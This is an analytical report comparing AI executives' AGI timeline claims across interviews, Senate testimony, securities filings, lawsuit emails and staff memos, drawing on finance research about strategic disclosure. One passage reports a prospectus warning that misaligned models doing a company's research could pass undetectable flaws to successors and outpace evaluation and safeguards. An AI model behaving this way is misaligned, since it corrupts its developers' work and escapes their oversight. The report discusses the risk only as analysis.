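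Anthropic's statements are the only pair in which the date itself seems to change. In an interview at Davos in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, predicted that AI would become better than people at almost everything in two or three years, which could mean as late as early 2028. In a written submission that March, the company told the White House science office to expect powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Officials therefore got the earlier date, perhaps by several months. However, the two statements may describe different events. Amodei said the improvement would be gradual, so AI could meet the company's threshold well before it met his.

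*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, reports that different framings of the same definition can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years. Those surveys were of experts, and an executive with a rehearsed answer may be steadier. Even so, a difference of a few months between two loosely worded statements is weak grounds for accusing an executive of tailoring claims to an audience.

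Hassabis's two statements are compatible. In July 2026, 2029 or 2030 was about three or four years away, which a speaker could reasonably call "a few short years". But he chose the vaguer and more urgent wording when he was asking for a regulator. A statement he made to investors would be a better comparison, and Alphabet's quarterly earnings calls are a natural place to look for one, as are Meta's for Mark Zuckerberg. On these calls, executives present results and take questions from financial analysts. The questions differ from a journalist's, but the company doesn't entirely control them.

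Differences in wording can easily make two forecasts seem further apart than they are. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. In the interview reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he called a similar event "more likely than not" by the same date. Someone who coded the second phrase as 51 per cent would find a drop in confidence where there probably was none.

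Consistent dates also do not show that a speaker has thought hard about them. According to a column published by NDTV, Altman admitted in the Bloomberg interview that 2025, a date he had earlier given for AGI, was "totally random". An executive could be consistent by repeating a random date to investors, senators and journalists.

### Prepared texts and answers

Someone who compared the podcast with only the written version of Amodei's 2023 testimony might wrongly conclude that he was willing to discuss human-level AI with technology enthusiasts but not with senators. In the written version, he sorted risks into short, medium and long term. He gave the medium-term risks two to three years and gave no date for the long-term ones, which included highly autonomous AI.

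At the hearing itself, the senators did get a timeline for something like AGI, but only after they raised the subject. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, says that superhuman AI is "perhaps just a couple of years away" and that he thinks all the witnesses agree. Amodei didn't accept this, and replied that the biological risks were likely in two to three years and that truly autonomous models were further off, though perhaps not by much.

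Amodei's answer is mild evidence of his candour, because Blumenthal had given him an easy opportunity to exaggerate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded an academic AI institute in Montreal, answered the same question next. He agreed that the timeline was worrying but put it anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades, a much wider range than Amodei's. Bengio can serve as a rough control, but one exchange can't show whether Amodei's interests or his closer view of the technology made the difference.

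Later in the hearing Senator Josh Hawley, who plainly favoured restricting components made in China, asked whether the United States should do so. Amodei said he didn't know much about the issue and spoke instead about keeping AI models out of the wrong hands. But when the discussion turned to moving chip production to America, he used his timeline to press the case. He said new factories would take perhaps five to seven years, while the frightening applications were only two to three years away. He had given the same two-to-three-year estimate before anyone mentioned factories, so he doesn't seem to have adjusted it for the argument.

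Altman put the AGI deadline near the start of his written testimony in May 2025, but he abandoned his script partway through his opening statement and gave no date for AGI in it. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records him telling the senators about a childhood spent learning to program in an attic in St Louis. A comparison of audiences would have to specify whether "senators" means the people who listened to him or the people who read the document. The deadline seems unlikely to have been central to a plan to persuade the committee, since he was willing to leave it out of his opening remarks.

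### Danger, rivalry and revenue

Executives' claims about the consequences of AI vary much more than the dates they predict. In his written testimony, Amodei told senators that rigorous safety tests might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. Anthropic's investors had read that whoever trained the best models would leave everyone else behind. On the podcast a week after the hearing, he stressed restraint and said Anthropic had not caused the previous winter's acceleration.

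These positions are consistent if Amodei wanted to lead an industry that strict rules would slow down. He argued to the senators that a company at the frontier could develop safety methods and see risks coming. But his testimony left out how decisive a commercial advantage Anthropic expected the winners to gain, and the deck extracts did not include his view that a slowdown might be necessary. A dataset that recorded only dates would not show this clear difference between audiences.

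When Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion funding round, it emphasised customer demand and reported that annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that annualised revenue was on course for nearly $10 billion by year-end, and that the company had told investors it could reach $70 billion by 2028.

A revenue forecast like this doesn't imply a date for AGI. Growing from $10 billion to $70 billion in three years means slightly less than doubling every year, a sharp slowdown after growing about tenfold in 2025. That may seem modest for a company that expected AI to beat people at almost everything by early 2028, but the delays that Amodei described to Patel could explain it, and competition might also keep prices low. Investors can at least check the forecast against the accounts.

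Altman's change of position on regulation is the strongest sign that an executive adjusted to an audience. He gave his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) to the subcommittee that Amodei addressed that July. According to Fortune (2025), Altman proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models. Blumenthal, the chairman, said at the July hearing that he too had concluded that some kind of regulatory agency was needed. In May 2025 Altman appeared before Ted Cruz, who wanted to protect the industry from heavy regulation. Altman said, according to Lima-Strong, that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous".

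In both years Altman's position was close to that of the senator chairing the hearing. He may have changed his mind in the two years between, and the politics had also changed, with a new president who wanted to remove what he saw as barriers to AI. The pattern would be more convincing if Altman had taken the two positions a week apart. Even then, it would show only that his policy advice changed with the audience, and an executive can adjust policy advice to suit an audience while still giving an honest forecast.

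Both men also talked about foreign rivals. Amodei warned in 2023 that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the technology's power to adversaries. He used his short timelines to argue for mandatory testing as well as a secure supply chain. In 2025, Altman followed his deadline with an appeal for data centres, energy and an American victory over authoritarian rivals.

### Volunteered and surveyed predictions

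The table compares statements that executives chose to make, or at least agreed to be interviewed about. An older collection of predictions can be used to examine whether people who speak in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned the collection, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed it in papers from 2012 and 2014. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version. Its compilers removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, among other entries, and added some they knew were missing. These changes reduced the list from 95 predictions to 65.

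People word their predictions in many ways, so AI Impacts recorded each one as the earliest year by which it implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The median of these years was 2037. AI Impacts then matched surveys with public predictions by people in similar fields, separating researchers who worked on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Survey | People surveyed | Median in public statements | Median in survey | Survey later by |
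|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years |

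AI Impacts makes a ballpark estimate that surveys give dates "on the order of a decade later" than public statements, but the evidence is thin. Three of the seven comparisons show no clear difference and one goes slightly the other way. The largest gap, 23 years, comes from comparing the Bainbridge survey with a miscellaneous group in which only six people had made predictions since 2000. AI Impacts gives the median for those six as 2062 in this comparison but as 2101 elsewhere on the same page. The later figure would make the survey 16 years earlier than the public statements. Without the Bainbridge survey, the remaining numerical differences average about five years.

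One limitation may instead hide part of the gap, by making public predictions look later than the beliefs behind them. Someone who says that AI will certainly exist by 2100 may privately expect it in 2050, but the dataset records 2100. Surveys usually ask for the year when a person thinks the chance reaches one half. AI Impacts considers it plausible on general grounds that public predictions tend to be earlier, and the data fit this, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

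Publication bias could produce a ten-year gap between groups even if everyone told a survey and a newspaper the same thing. The opinions that reach the public are an unrepresentative sample of those that people hold. Surveys include people who have nothing exciting to say, and usually let them answer more or less anonymously. People make public predictions only when they think them worth announcing, and an editor or conference organiser often has to agree. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2090 has little reason to write an article about it. AI Impacts expects those who volunteer predictions to include more people with exciting views or strong agendas.

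The group a forecaster belongs to seems to affect their timeline more than whether someone asked for the prediction. Among predictions made since 2000, the median for AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers. Selection or motivated belief could explain the gap. Executives of AGI companies resemble AGI researchers far more than they resemble other AI researchers, so a survey of AI researchers in general is a poor guide to what those executives privately believe.

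AI Impacts also found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and how far away they predicted AI to be. This gives little support to the theory that people predict AI will arrive in time to benefit them, which would lead older people to predict shorter timelines. Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, but mostly different people made them, so this doesn't show that individuals kept postponing their deadlines.

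These predictions all predate ChatGPT and the present companies' enormous funding rounds, and most came from researchers and futurists with much less money at stake. The difference today is larger. The RAND review gives 2047 as the median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers for machines that outperform people at every task. In early 2026, leaders of the main laboratories were among those who placed AGI one to four years away. The two estimates are nearly two decades apart, but the survey is older, its definition is more demanding and its respondents are different people. It also can't show how an AI executive would answer the same question anonymously.

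## Securities filings, court records and internal messages

Securities filings and internal messages are better evidence of what people in a company believe than interviews, which every audience can read and in which a speaker risks little by saying something false. A false statement in a filing can lead to a lawsuit, and an internal message may reach only people who already know how the work is going. But lawyers write filings to be cautious, managers write to staff to motivate or calm them, and the emails that become public in court are the ones a litigant wanted to show.

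### What a prospectus can reveal

US law lets people who bought a company's shares sue if its registration statement contained a false claim that a reasonable investor would care about. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, as they generally would if an executive had misled them in an interview. They can also sue the chief executive, who must sign the statement, and anyone else who signed it.

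In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a company that writes "we believe" in a registration statement asserts at least one fact, namely that it holds the belief. The statement isn't false merely because a forecast in it fails. But if a company wrote that it believed AGI would arrive in 2027 while its leaders privately expected 2035, its shareholders could have a case against it, though someone who heard the same claim at a conference probably would not.

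Congress shields many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits if adequate warnings accompany them, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs). A company going public therefore has a reason to omit a date from its filing even if its chief executive believes it. The omission is much weaker evidence that the executive doubts the date than a conflicting date in the filing would be.

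Risk factors are slanted towards listing dangers, since lawyers have little reason to leave one out. The law requires these disclosures, and Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* explains that they inform investors of pitfalls and shield the company from later liability. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A warning that a project "may" fail is compatible with either a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of failure.

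A company uses the parts of a prospectus outside the risk factors to sell shares, so it will want them to sound as optimistic as its lawyers allow. If those parts are more cautious than the chief executive was in public, the usual caution of risk factors can't explain the difference.

### Musk's data centres in space

The clearest conflict between a filing and an executive's public claim concerns computing in space. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and plans to put solar-powered data centres in orbit. At Davos in January 2026, Musk called the idea "a no-brainer" and said that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two to three years, or by January 2028 to January 2029. After announcing the merger, he said that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale".

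SpaceX submitted its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the regulator on 30 March. In April, Reuters reported that a draft described the orbital computing plans as early-stage work that relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". SpaceX made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 20 May and amended it on 1 June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the warning and added that some of the company's initiatives might need technologies that do not exist.

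SpaceX told investors that neither it nor anyone else had ever operated, or tried to operate, AI computing in orbit. Any competent lawyer would have insisted on such a warning, whether Musk privately expected success in 2028 or never. The warning is therefore about as likely under the sincere-belief hypothesis as under the strategic-messaging one, and its Bayes factor is close to 1. The car site Jalopnik went too far with its headline, *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*.

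In its prospectus summary, SpaceX calls itself "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale" and claims to have already solved the hardest part of developing the satellites. It expects to begin deploying them "as early as 2028". On cost, however, it says only that it believes orbital data centres can "eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time".

| Question | Musk in public, early 2026 | Prospectus summary | Risk factors |
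|---|---|---|---|
| When will deployment begin? | Not reported | "As early as 2028" | Timeline may be "difficult or impossible to determine" |
| When will space be cheaper? | Within two to three years | "Eventually" | May never be commercially viable |
| Does AI need to move to space? | "Obviously the only way to scale" | The Sun is the "only truly scalable solution" to energy limits on Earth | Data centres on Earth may be enough if demand for AI slows |

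SpaceX repeated Musk's argument about scale almost word for word, but not the date he gave for cost. A date two or three years away would presumably have appealed to people deciding whether to buy the shares.

Musk's date is also hard to fit with SpaceX's own schedule. If the company launched its first AI satellites on 1 January 2028, the earliest day its forecast allows, space would have about a year to become the cheapest place for AI by Musk's later date, and almost no time by his earlier one. "As early as 2028" is also only the earliest possible start of deployment, so SpaceX could launch in 2031 without contradicting its forecast.

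The plan also depends on Starship, the company's new rocket. SpaceX told investors that AI satellites "at scale" need a fully reusable Starship to be economically compelling. By June 2026 Starship had made twelve test flights, and the company expected it to begin carrying payloads to orbit later that year. SpaceX's goal is to deploy 100 gigawatts of computing power a year. At 100 kilowatts per metric ton of satellite, this means launching a million tons a year, about 450 times the 2,213 tons SpaceX launched in 2025. Space could become the cheapest option before SpaceX reached that scale.

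None of this strictly contradicts Musk, since "eventually" could mean 2028. He might also have been comparing only energy costs, or the cost of building the next data centre on Earth with the cost of putting the next one in orbit. But even allowing for the slant of risk factors, his claim and the summary still differ, which suggests that SpaceX was unwilling to accept legal responsibility for his date.

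The prospectus leaves out Musk's date, but that doesn't show he disbelieved it. He may have been sincere and unusually optimistic, while colleagues, bankers or lawyers refused to include the date. Or he may have chosen a near date to impress his audience at Davos. His missed robotaxi deadline is consistent with both explanations. An internal cost forecast from January 2026 would be much better evidence. If it put the crossover in the late 2030s and Musk had read it, his sincerity would be much harder to believe.

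SpaceX's prospectus still contains some bold claims after legal review. The company estimates that its businesses could address a market worth $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion from AI, and believes this is the largest in human history. A risk factor warns that the estimates may be inaccurate. Companies can evidently make very large claims about market size if they don't say when the money will arrive.

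### AGI in the SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX's glossary defines AI, frontier models and even a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation, which uses the full energy output of its star, but it has no entry for AGI. The summary describes the company's AI plans through products and computing power, and gives no date for reaching human-level AI. SpaceX expects future versions of Grok, its AI model, to have trillions of parameters (the values a model adjusts in training), and thinks this "could represent a step change" in their intelligence. It is also developing Macrohard, a system intended to create a software company run entirely by AI.

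In 2024, Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by 2026, the year of the offering. The summary neither repeats nor withdraws this forecast, so investors would have had to check his interviews to find out whether he still held it.

SpaceX could have left AGI out for ordinary reasons. The term has no agreed definition, and giving a date for it would create legal risk. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic, so it can earn money from AI even if Grok is not the first model to reach some threshold. A sceptic could reply that human-level AI within a year or so would transform every business in the prospectus, and that a company expecting it would surely mention it. That is a reasonable argument about SpaceX's plans but a weaker one about Musk's beliefs, because he can hold a forecast that his company doesn't use.

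### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the global AI industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Six weeks later, on 26 October, Anthropic made its S-1 public. The filing's readers, unlike the essay's, were deciding whether to invest in a company that was growing extremely fast.

Amodei wrote the essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell stock, when securities rules limited what the company could say. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of the S-1, in a notice that gave neither a price nor a number of shares. Amodei presumably knew that prospective shareholders and their lawyers would read the essay, so it was a guarded statement, as the filing was.

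*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes the sentence in Amodei's essay that comes closest to a timeline. He wrote that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and researchers used the time well, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This suggests that he thinks those levels are fairly close, since someone who expected them in 2060 would have much less reason to argue for two more years now. But the sentence gives no date, and it fits an expectation of 2027 about as well as one of 2030.

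According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in the S-1 that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. The company's 2023 pitch deck predicted that the makers of the best "2025/26 models" would gain an unbeatable lead. Those years have arrived, and the race still looks close. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, although its revenue grew by 45 per cent in three months. The forecast covered the years after those models, so it could still come true.

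Anthropic described part of this process in the present tense, telling investors in a passage quoted by Nolan that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developers intended, could therefore damage the work used to train later models. According to CBS News, Anthropic also warned in the section on self-improvement that models could pass flaws on to their successors in ways that are hard to detect, and that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

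These warnings describe a process that has partly begun, but they include no date for its completion. Neither CBS News nor Nolan reports a date for full self-improvement, and Mowshowitz has none among his ten main takeaways. The lack of a date in the coverage is notable because the S-1 appeared at the start of the period in which Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI systems. Investors might well have wanted to know whether the company still stood by that forecast, although a lawyer would have had an equally good reason to avoid the question.

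Amodei's essay and the S-1 are compatible on slowing down. In the essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals don't, but that it thinks the rest of the plan would do no good unless they joined in. A sincere supporter of a slowdown could hold this view, because stopping alone might only let a rival take the lead, but it is also the version of the policy that costs shareholders least.

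### Does the filing play the danger down?

Commentators had nearly opposite impressions of the prospectus. Nolan called its warnings "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company trying to go public. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety. He called this "not an ordinary technology risk". Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely for years, complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine.

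They can all be right, because they compared the filing with different things. A warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary compared with the prospectus of a software company or a restaurant chain, but restrained compared with what Amodei has said elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In the sentence she quotes from the S-1, Anthropic states only that its technology "could" pose such risks.

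If Mowshowitz is right, the filing is notable because it goes against the usual slant of risk factors. A company that wants protection from lawsuits should describe dangers fully, so playing one down would suggest another motive, such as the wish to look like a normal business. But risk factors seldom give numerical probabilities, and Anthropic disclosed that the concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization". The filing shows a difference in tone between two audiences, but not that Anthropic's leaders gave investors a different timeline.

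In the video for the roadshow, the series of presentations a company gives before selling its shares, Amodei told investors that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) adds that he spoke of managing the risks carefully while running a viable business. On the day trading began, he again spoke of "very real risks". His remarks to investors focused more on miracles and less on delay than his essay did, which is roughly what the strategic-messaging hypothesis would predict. But he mentioned both benefits and dangers to investors, and none of these remarks contains a date that could be compared with another.

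### How investors responded

Anthropic amended its S-1 in November, adding results for the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, and the proposed price was $70 to $78 a share. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. Moran reports that trading opened at $111.50, about a third above the offer price. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the offering as the largest IPO ever. Orders came to nearly seven times the available shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

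The risk factors did not prevent a record sale. Investors may have treated the warnings as boilerplate, or as a sign that the technology was powerful and therefore valuable. The shares might have sold for more without the warnings, but nobody can observe that, so it would be a mistake to assume that mentioning extinction cost Anthropic money and that the company must therefore have been sincere.

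The sceptics quoted in the press had more conventional worries. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation was too high and was unsure how large the market would be and how well Anthropic could hold off competitors, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for individual investors. It seems likely that many of them had seen Amodei in an interview and few had read the prospectus, so the statements that carry the most legal risk may not be the ones that influence these buyers most.

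Similarly, SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and the total rose to more than $85 billion after its underwriters exercised their option to buy additional shares. Its warnings about orbital computing had been in the news since April.

An S-1 prospectus from OpenAI would be especially useful because Altman has given more definite dates for AGI than most of his rivals: by January 2029 to senators, and by the end of 2026 to TIME. It would show whether the company was prepared to write either claim under a heading such as "we believe". OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but Altman said it had delayed the offering to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Asianet Newsable reports that a listing is not expected before 2027.

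### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

Private messages avoid some of these problems, since people emailing a co-founder rarely have a securities lawsuit in mind. The largest public collection of such messages from an AI company comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found and fund the organisation, then sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had broken their promise to run it as a nonprofit for the public good. Both sides have since released old emails that help their case.

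In March 2024 OpenAI published several of these emails on its website. In one, from January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". The exchange was useful to OpenAI because Musk was now accusing it of abandoning openness. Sutskever was writing about building powerful AI as a practical matter years before OpenAI had a product to sell, but he gave no date. The message was private, but Musk was one of OpenAI's main funders, so writing to him was somewhat like writing to an investor.

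In another of the published emails, sent in December 2018 after he had left OpenAI's board, Musk put the company's chance of being relevant next to Google and DeepMind at 0 per cent, "not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Its resources did change dramatically, beginning with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, so OpenAI's later success does not show that the forecast was wrong. Musk also had an interest in making this argument, having proposed earlier that year that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, and people exaggerate in private too, especially when they want their colleagues to do something.

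Witnesses at the 2026 trial testified under oath, so they risked prosecution if they knowingly lied about their beliefs. But lawyers chose the questions, and the dispute was mainly about what OpenAI's founders had promised one another. If nobody asked a witness about AGI timelines, the witness's silence on the subject is very weak evidence of what they believed.

The famous emails reflect what the lawyers chose to quote as much as what the founders believed. Anyone using the record to study timelines would therefore need to search all the available exhibits for dated forecasts, including those that neither side quoted in public.

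### What executives tell their staff

Employees are harder to mislead than the public because many of them can see the models for themselves. Executives also need to motivate employees, and at a large company any message to all staff may reach a reporter the same day.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale of five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Executives told staff that the company was on the first level but close to the second, defined as systems that can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate. Two months later, Altman wrote in a public essay that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two or three thousand days is roughly five and a half to eight years.

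Someone who expects rapid progress can believe both the modest position on the scale and the essay's ambitious forecast. The scale, as Bloomberg described it, had no dates, so it offers no timeline to compare with the essay's. OpenAI also said that it planned to share the levels with investors, so it was not giving employees a confidential view.

Altman's message to OpenAI staff in November 2025 was gloomier than his public statements. According to The Information, he warned that Google's recent progress could create "temporary economic headwinds" for the company. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced its 2028 target for an autonomous AI researcher. The memo is good evidence that Altman was more worried about competition than that announcement might have suggested. It doesn't show much about his timeline, since OpenAI could lose customers to Google while the whole field advances on schedule.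 If anything, Google's strong results were a reason to expect AGI sooner.

More direct evidence about timelines comes from July 2026, when Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. He probably meant it, since executives have little obvious reason to invent such a disappointment, although it could also have helped to explain weak results to the employees responsible for them. A year earlier he had written in a public letter that superintelligence was "now in sight". The two statements were made too far apart for a close comparison, and a slow year for agents doesn't imply any particular date for superintelligence. It would be better to compare what he told employees with what he told financial analysts about agents in July 2026. If he told the analysts that progress was faster than expected while telling employees that it was slower, that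 would be much stronger evidence of strategic messaging than any risk factor in a securities filing.

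## How finance researchers detect strategic optimism

Finance researchers can't directly observe what executives believe either, but they can compare thousands of companies using exact dates and share prices. This lets them check whether executives talk differently when they would benefit from a higher or lower share price. Some of these methods might work on AI timeline claims, but many of their problems would carry over too.

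### Good news before a share sale

A listed company that sells new shares raises more money if its share price is high. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, studied how much companies disclosed before such sales. Their sample was 41 small industrial companies in 1992, according to *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013). The companies disclosed far more from six months before the offering, particularly in the categories where they had the most discretion. The increase remained after Lang and Lundholm controlled for current and future earnings, and it tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling.

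An honest company also has a reason to disclose more before an offering, because outsiders pay less for shares in a company they know little about. Lang and Lundholm used share prices to distinguish honest disclosure from hype. Shares in companies that had kept their disclosure steady rose before the offering and fell only slightly when the companies announced it. Shares in companies that had increased their disclosure also rose beforehand, but they fell much more at the announcement and kept losing value afterwards. This suggests that the extra disclosure had pushed the price too high.

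Shroff and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about a later period. In 2005 the US securities regulator relaxed its limits on what companies could say before an offering. Companies then issued about 36 per cent more forecasts and 17 per cent more press releases in the 90 days before filing, and a disproportionate share of the added news was good. But good news before the offering did not predict poor returns after it. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed by about a sixth, a sign that investors were more equally informed. Shroff and colleagues warn that their test for later price falls had limited statistical power, so they can't rule out hype.

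A burst of optimism before a funding round could therefore be hype or candour. Counting the statements can't distinguish the two, so the researchers had to look at what happened to the share price afterwards. Lang and Lundholm also found no increase in forward-looking statements, which securities law expressly discouraged before an offering. A predicted date for AGI would count as a forward-looking statement.

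A deeper problem is that companies choose when to sell shares. A company that has had an unusually good year has more good news to report and may also decide to raise money then. A new model might likewise lead an AI company to raise money and its chief executive to sincerely believe in a shorter timeline.

### Dates set in advance

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying events whose dates were set long before anyone knew what the news would be. One early attempt used stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. That price is usually the market price on the day of the award, so an executive about to receive options wants the share price to be low that day and rise afterwards.

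Aboody and Kasznik examined 2,039 option awards to the chief executives of 572 companies between 1992 and 1996. These companies made awards on almost the same date each year, which should have prevented executives from choosing a favourable day, Buell (1999) explains in an account for Stanford's business school. Companies were more likely to disclose bad news before the award and tended to hold good news until after it. A $1 lower exercise price raised the value of an option by about 68 cents, or $44,200 on an average award of 65,000 options. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) reports that the shares returned almost 2 per cent more than expected in the 30 days after the awards.

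Lie proposed backdating as another explanation for such price patterns. Companies might be waiting to see how the share price moved, then recording the award on an earlier day when the price had been low. This can make honest news look strategically timed, because the lowest price in a month is likely to come just after bad news and just before good news.

Aboody and Kasznik counted an award as scheduled if it came within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's award, and this two-week window left room for backdating. Heron and Lie (2006) report in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* that the price pattern disappeared when Lie counted only awards within one day of the anniversary. They then looked at 3,735 unscheduled awards made after August 2002, when executives were first required to report awards within two business days. They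 found no unusual price movement around awards reported within one day, but the pattern remained for those reported later.

Later evidence gave the original suspicion some support, though. After the backdating scandal, many companies began setting award dates in advance. Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), in *Right on Schedule*, still found that share prices fell abnormally before scheduled awards and rose abnormally afterwards. Backdating can't explain this pattern, because the dates were already fixed. They also documented several ways executives lowered the price, including changing what they disclosed and when.

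*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) offers the best design for studying timeline claims. Companies often pay executives in shares or options that vest on a schedule set several years earlier. Executives gain full rights to them at vesting, and many sell soon afterwards to spread their risk. Chief executives sold some shares in 57 per cent of the months in which shares vested. A board setting the schedule could hardly have known which month would bring good news three years later.

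Edmans and colleagues collected 337,547 news releases from 2002 to 2011 and separated discretionary news, whose timing was largely up to the chief executive, such as product announcements, from news that had to come out around a certain date, such as quarterly results. In months when the vesting schedule suggested that the chief executive would sell shares, companies released 0.57 more discretionary items, 20 per cent above the average of 2.79. Only the positive items increased, and there was no increase in news that companies had little freedom to time.

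The 20 per cent figure is an estimate for months in which vesting leads to a sale. After controlling for other influences, Edmans and colleagues found that vesting raised the probability of a sale by only about 11 percentage points, so the average vesting month had about 0.06 extra items (0.11 × 0.57), an increase of roughly 2 per cent. They could detect such a small change because their sample was very large.

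They also tested several innocent explanations. Vesting is concentrated in the first quarter, when most companies report their annual results, so they compared each company with itself and adjusted for the time of year. They found no increase in news around false vesting dates set six months after the real ones, or when the only options vesting were not worth exercising because the share price was too low. A seasonal pattern would be unlikely to disappear in both cases.

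Discretionary news fell in the month before vesting and the month after, which suggests that executives were moving news into the vesting month. A chief executive who was only feeling more optimistic as the date approached would have no obvious reason to release less news the month before, so the pattern is hard to explain as either motivated belief or coincidence.

Share prices rose more after news in vesting months than after news in other months, but part of the rise faded within a month.

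| Period after a discretionary news release | Abnormal return, vesting months | Abnormal return, other months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.31% | 0.16% |
| 16 days | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| 31 days | 0.25% | 0.19% |

The median chief executive who released news around a vesting date sold shares five days later. A 0.40 per cent rise is worth about $21,000 on the average $5.26 million of equity that vests in a year. This is a small reward for the head of a large company, but moving an announcement by a few weeks is legal and takes little effort.

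Edmans and colleagues found no sign that investors discounted news from chief executives who had released unusually large amounts of it in past vesting months. In the cheap-talk model, by contrast, listeners know the speaker's bias and allow for it. Investors may have missed the bias because vesting schedules are in the footnotes of filings, where they are easy to miss, whereas it is obvious that the head of an AI company benefits from enthusiasm about AI.

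None of this required anyone to say anything false. An AI executive could hold a real research result until the week of a funding round without changing any forecast. A study using this design to find strategic messaging about timelines would have to measure whether the predicted date moved, as well as how often the executive spoke.

### Tone that the results don't justify

Other researchers measure the tone of the words. A simple method subtracts the number of negative words in a text from the number of positive ones, then divides the difference by the combined number of both. A press release with 30 positive words and 10 negative ones would score 0.5. A high score alone is weak evidence of strategic optimism, because a company that has done well should sound cheerful.

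In *Tone Management*, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014) dealt with this by estimating how positive an earnings press release should sound given the company's performance, risk and complexity. They treated any excess as abnormal tone. If companies with similar results typically scored 0.3, the release in the example would have an abnormal tone of 0.2.

Huang and colleagues found that abnormally positive tone in a company's announcement predicted lower earnings and cash flows later. Share prices rose when the announcement came out and fell back over the next one or two quarters. Companies also tended to sound too positive around share offerings and acquisitions, when a high price helps them, and less positive around option awards, when a low price helps the executive. The researchers concluded that managers were using tone to mislead investors.

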